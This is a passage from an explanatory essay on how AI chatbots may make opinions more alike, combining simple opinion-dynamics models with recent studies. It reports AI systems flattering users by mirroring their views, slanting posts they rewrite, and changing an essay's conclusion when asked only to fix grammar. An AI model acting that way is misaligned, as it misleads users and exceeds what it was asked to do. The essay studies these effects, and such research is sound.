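s(1 − w)(d − h).

Two users who start in different places both move toward the same d. Subtracting one new opinion from the other cancels d, and the difference between the users comes out at 1 − s(1 − w) times the old difference. This holds for every pair, so each round of conversations multiplies the spread of opinions in the population (their standard deviation) by

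1 − s(1 − w).

With s at 0.1, the results are:

| Mirroring weight w | Gap between AI and user, as a share of the user's distance from the default | Spread left after 10 conversations | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 82% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Mirroring thus helps preserve the differences between people, even as it narrows the gap between the AI and each user. The AI that would do worst in a sycophancy test does the least to make its users alike or to move their average opinion. If the average starts at 3 and the AI's default is 6, ten conversations bring the average to 4.95 without mirroring and to 3.55 with w at 0.8.

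This result assumes that people have no attachment to their starting opinions, that nothing else influences them and that there is only one default. The assumption about attachment matters most. If people stay attached to the opinions they held before they first used the AI, then in Friedkin and Johnsen's model (1 − s)/(1 − sw) of the spread remains, however many conversations follow. This is 90% without mirroring and 98% with w at 0.8. So the same susceptibility can remove nearly all the variety in a population or hardly any of it, and one-session experiments can't show which will happen.

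If other experiences add a random change with a standard deviation of 0.3 points to each person's opinion between conversations, the spread stops falling once these changes widen it as much as the conversations narrow it. It settles at about 0.7 points without mirroring and 1.5 points with w at 0.8.

The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the AI equally often. When only some people use it, the AI can make opinions more varied. Suppose opinions start around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the default is 8, and half the population has ten conversations with an AI that never mirrors. The users' opinions become much more alike, but their average rises to 6.3 while everyone else's stays around 3, so the standard deviation across the whole population rises from 1 to 1.8.

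### When the AI rewrites what people tell each other

An AI can influence people who never talk with it by changing the messages they read. For more than two years, for example, LinkedIn offered users an AI tool that improved their posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how such tools slant posts and modeled the slant's effect in a social network.

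Researchers had nine LLMs draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it moved them toward "in favor" on every topic in that test except atheism. The scores came from sentence embeddings, so a cheerful tone might register as support. But adding a conservative viewpoint to the system prompt weakened or reversed the slant on abortion, so the scores probably reflect the position at least in part.

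The network model adapts Friedkin and Johnsen's. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see in their contacts' AI-rewritten posts, with weight 1 − λ. In the simplest version, the opinion in a rewritten post is a weighted average of the author's opinion, with weight w, and a default, with weight 1 − w. The AI's stance in a conversation has the same form.

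Call B the amount by which one round of rewriting shifts the average post. Readers take on (1 − λ)B of it. They then write posts from their shifted opinions, the AI preserves a share w of that shift, and it adds B again. If everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the total shift in the average opinion is

(1 − λ)B[1 + w(1 − λ) + w²(1 − λ)² + …] = (1 − λ)B/[1 − w(1 − λ)].

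With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.9, the long-run shift is 4.7 times B. With λ at 0.5, the shift is slightly smaller than B. The network therefore amplifies the slant only when people are fairly willing to abandon their original opinions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, using the slants they had measured for Gemma. When 60% of users passed every post through the AI, the long-run average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off slant. The shift was largest when the two sides were nearly equal in size and the AI favored the smaller one.

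The 8.9 is the highest ratio across many settings, and even at that ratio a slant of 0.01 would become a shift of only about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. The network and the AI's slant came from real data, but the researchers drew people's opinions and stubbornness at random. Nobody has yet tested whether real users would accept the edits or whether their contacts would change their minds.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also show that a platform can easily change the slant. They reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Most of that difference came from a single line in the instructions, in which X asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives." Without that line, the remaining difference was not statistically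 significant. The posts were from 2016 and covered only abortion, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

### Groups in which LLMs play the people

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. In this October study, LLMs played the human participants, each with assigned characteristics such as religion, education and politics. Over seven rounds, each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale and heard another person's view. In most conditions, they also heard from an AI adviser.

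In mixed groups, a neutral adviser changed the final average rating by 0.07 points compared with discussions that had no adviser. An adviser that disagreed with the person changed it by 0.12 points, or by 0.21 if it also knew the person's characteristics. In groups of similar people, the neutral adviser's effect was larger, at 0.12 points. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push each other toward extremes and that a neutral adviser interrupts this.

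These figures are absolute differences, so they include chance variation and don't show which way opinions moved. The large effect of personal characteristics also conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personalization adds very little with real people. An LLM playing a religious conservative may respond to arguments aimed at that group more readily than a real religious conservative would. Grisold and Schneider offer their findings as hypotheses to test, not as direct evidence about human groups.

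Simulated people also become more alike for reasons other than influence. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 25 LLM agents for ten rounds and compared them with the same agents working alone. The solitary agents lost 44% of the variance in their positions on average, just from rereading their own earlier text. The groups ended with even less variance in 98 of 108 runs.

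The choice of LLM can affect the outcome more than any feature of the simulated society. In simulations by Cau and colleagues, Llama agents drifted toward agreement with the statement in most networks. Gemma agents in the same networks stayed split about evenly between the two extremes for all 100 rounds.

### The slower loop through retraining

When a company retrains its AI on recent text and feedback, some of that data comes from people whom earlier versions influenced. In the simple model, this moves the default d toward the average opinion of the AI's users. Retraining therefore changes the opinion they converge on, but the spread shrinks exactly as fast as before because d cancels out of the difference between any two users' opinions.

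*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) proves a similar result for writing style. When writers are equally willing to conform, retraining a shared model shifts their common style but doesn't change how much they differ from one another. If each writer has a personal model that learns mostly from that writer, distinct styles can survive indefinitely.

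*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) is the best experimental starting point. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged faces and saw the AI's answer after each judgment. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% before they saw any of the AI's answers to 61% in the last block of trials.

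When people took the AI's place in the chain, the bias didn't grow. The AI amplified it because the human answers were inconsistent, so favoring the more common answer was a good way to predict them. An AI trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias reproduced that bias. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, the AI called every set "more sad."

This experiment ran the loop once, from people to an AI to other people, and didn't retrain the AI on the second group's answers. It also tested quick judgments that have a right answer, and people may give up a guess about 12 faces much more easily than a view on abortion. Unlike a chatbot, the AI in the experiment was trained to predict a single label.

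In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population becomes stuck on a false one. They looked for this loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a copy of the ChatGPT site.

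The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three switches to a newer version. Among heavy users, six analyses that followed the same individuals all suggested that variety fell after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because other events could have coincided with the switches.

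Even a solid decline wouldn't show that opinions had converged. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion use many of the same concepts, and someone who stops asking about religion hasn't necessarily changed their religious views. People may also ask a new version different questions because it is better at other tasks.

**Theory.** Qiu and colleagues also built a model in which users and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps gathering evidence of their own. But users treat the AI's estimate as independent when it already contains theirs, so the same evidence gets counted again and again. If the AI gives each of n users a trust weight λ₁ and each user gives the AI a weight λ₂, the group becomes permanently stuck on a false estimate when

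nλ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights exceed 0.1. With millions of users, it looks almost inevitable if λ₁ stays the same as the population grows. But if the AI divides one unit of trust among all its users, λ₁ is 1/n and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust per person tends to fall as groups grow. Nobody has measured how it falls for a commercial chatbot, so the threshold doesn't yet predict anything about such a system.

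In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead study whose information counts in the final consensus. They add an AI to DeGroot's averaging model that trains on people's current beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In their model, the best consensus is the plain average of what everyone knew at the start.

Segregated groups miss that target even without an AI. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and people are five times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups. In the model, the larger group has 76% of the influence but only 67% of the information. An AI that retrains quickly learns from beliefs that already contain this distortion and passes it back.

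Acemoglu and colleagues prove that below a certain speed of retraining, some choices of training weights improve the consensus across a whole range of social networks and patterns of AI use, but above that speed essentially none do. They also find that separate AIs, each trained on people who know about its topic, always improve learning, and that replacing them with one global AI worsens learning on at least one topic.

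The theory doesn't predict whether differences of opinion survive, because everyone in this model eventually agrees, with or without an AI. It also requires a true answer to compare the consensus with, so it suits a question about the effects of tariffs better than one about whether abortion is wrong.

### Opinions or only writing style?

The evidence that people's writing is becoming more similar is much stronger than the evidence that their opinions are. A study of more than 880,000 texts found that the spread of LLMs made style more uniform without changing the overall meaning (summarized in SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar*, 2026).

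Other evidence suggests some of the meaning changes too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who let an LLM write much of the text than among people who had no LLM. However, participants chose how heavily to use it, and people without a strong view may have been more willing to let it write for them.

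Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test by having three LLMs edit 86 student essays from 2021. The LLMs' edits all moved the essays' meaning in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions. Sometimes an LLM that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed an essay's conclusion.

These are changes in text, and the writer may still hold the original view. But readers see only the text, so the mechanism that Tsirtsis and colleagues describe could lead a population to converge on opinions that few of its members held at first.

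Evidence about the writers' own opinions is more limited. Jakesch and colleagues found in an experiment that slanted writing assistants can shift them. Liu (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *AI与人*, that such an effect still appeared in a survey weeks later. If everyone used the same slanted tool, the average opinion would probably shift, but people wouldn't necessarily become more alike. If everyone moved up one point, they would be as divided as before. The spread shrinks only if people far from the AI's position move more than people close to it.

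That did happen in the spoken conversations about feminism when the AI argued that feminism has not gone far enough. But when Hewitt and colleagues had Americans discuss policy with ordinary chatbots, the spread of opinions didn't fall. On current evidence, a persuasive AI with one fixed position probably can make opinions more alike, but it isn't yet known whether the chatbots people actually use do.

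Some forces also push in the other direction. Liu reports that the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi thinks new local cultures keep appearing even as globalization reduces large-scale variety, such as the number of languages. Some people now avoid words that sound like AI. This should preserve variety in writing style more than in opinions, because an opinion picked up from a chatbot doesn't sound different from one picked up elsewhere.

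### Would competing models preserve variety?

The simple model has one default stance, but people can choose among several AIs with different defaults. If half the population always uses an AI with a default of 3 and the other half always uses one with a default of 7, opinions gather around 3 and 7 instead of a single point. Differences within each half still disappear. If people pick the AI closest to their own politics, they form two uniform camps that match the existing division.

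Switching between AIs removes most of this protection. If people choose an AI at random for each conversation, the pulls toward 3 and 7 largely cancel. With s at 0.1 and no mirroring, the spread of opinions settles at 23% of the spread of the defaults, or about half a point.

Competition also helps only if the chatbots' defaults differ. In *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), models from five companies answered the questions of 195 *New York Times* debates. Only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that LLMs from different families slanted posts in largely the same ways. Differences among chatbots on particular political proposals, such as Grok's in the Swedish audit, are therefore a poor guide to how much variety they offer overall.

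Using several models broadens the range of arguments when people ask for variety. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 74%. The five found nearly every argument that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made.

Variety among models may matter more for later generations of AI. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of training text among different numbers of models and retrained them on their own output ten times. A diverse set of models maintained its performance better than a few dominant ones did. This supports the idea that competition protects the AIs' knowledge, but the experiment included no people, so it doesn't show whether competition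 benefits users' opinions.

For now, mirroring probably does more than competition to keep users' opinions apart. The major chatbots draw on much the same arguments, but many adjust their stance to each user.
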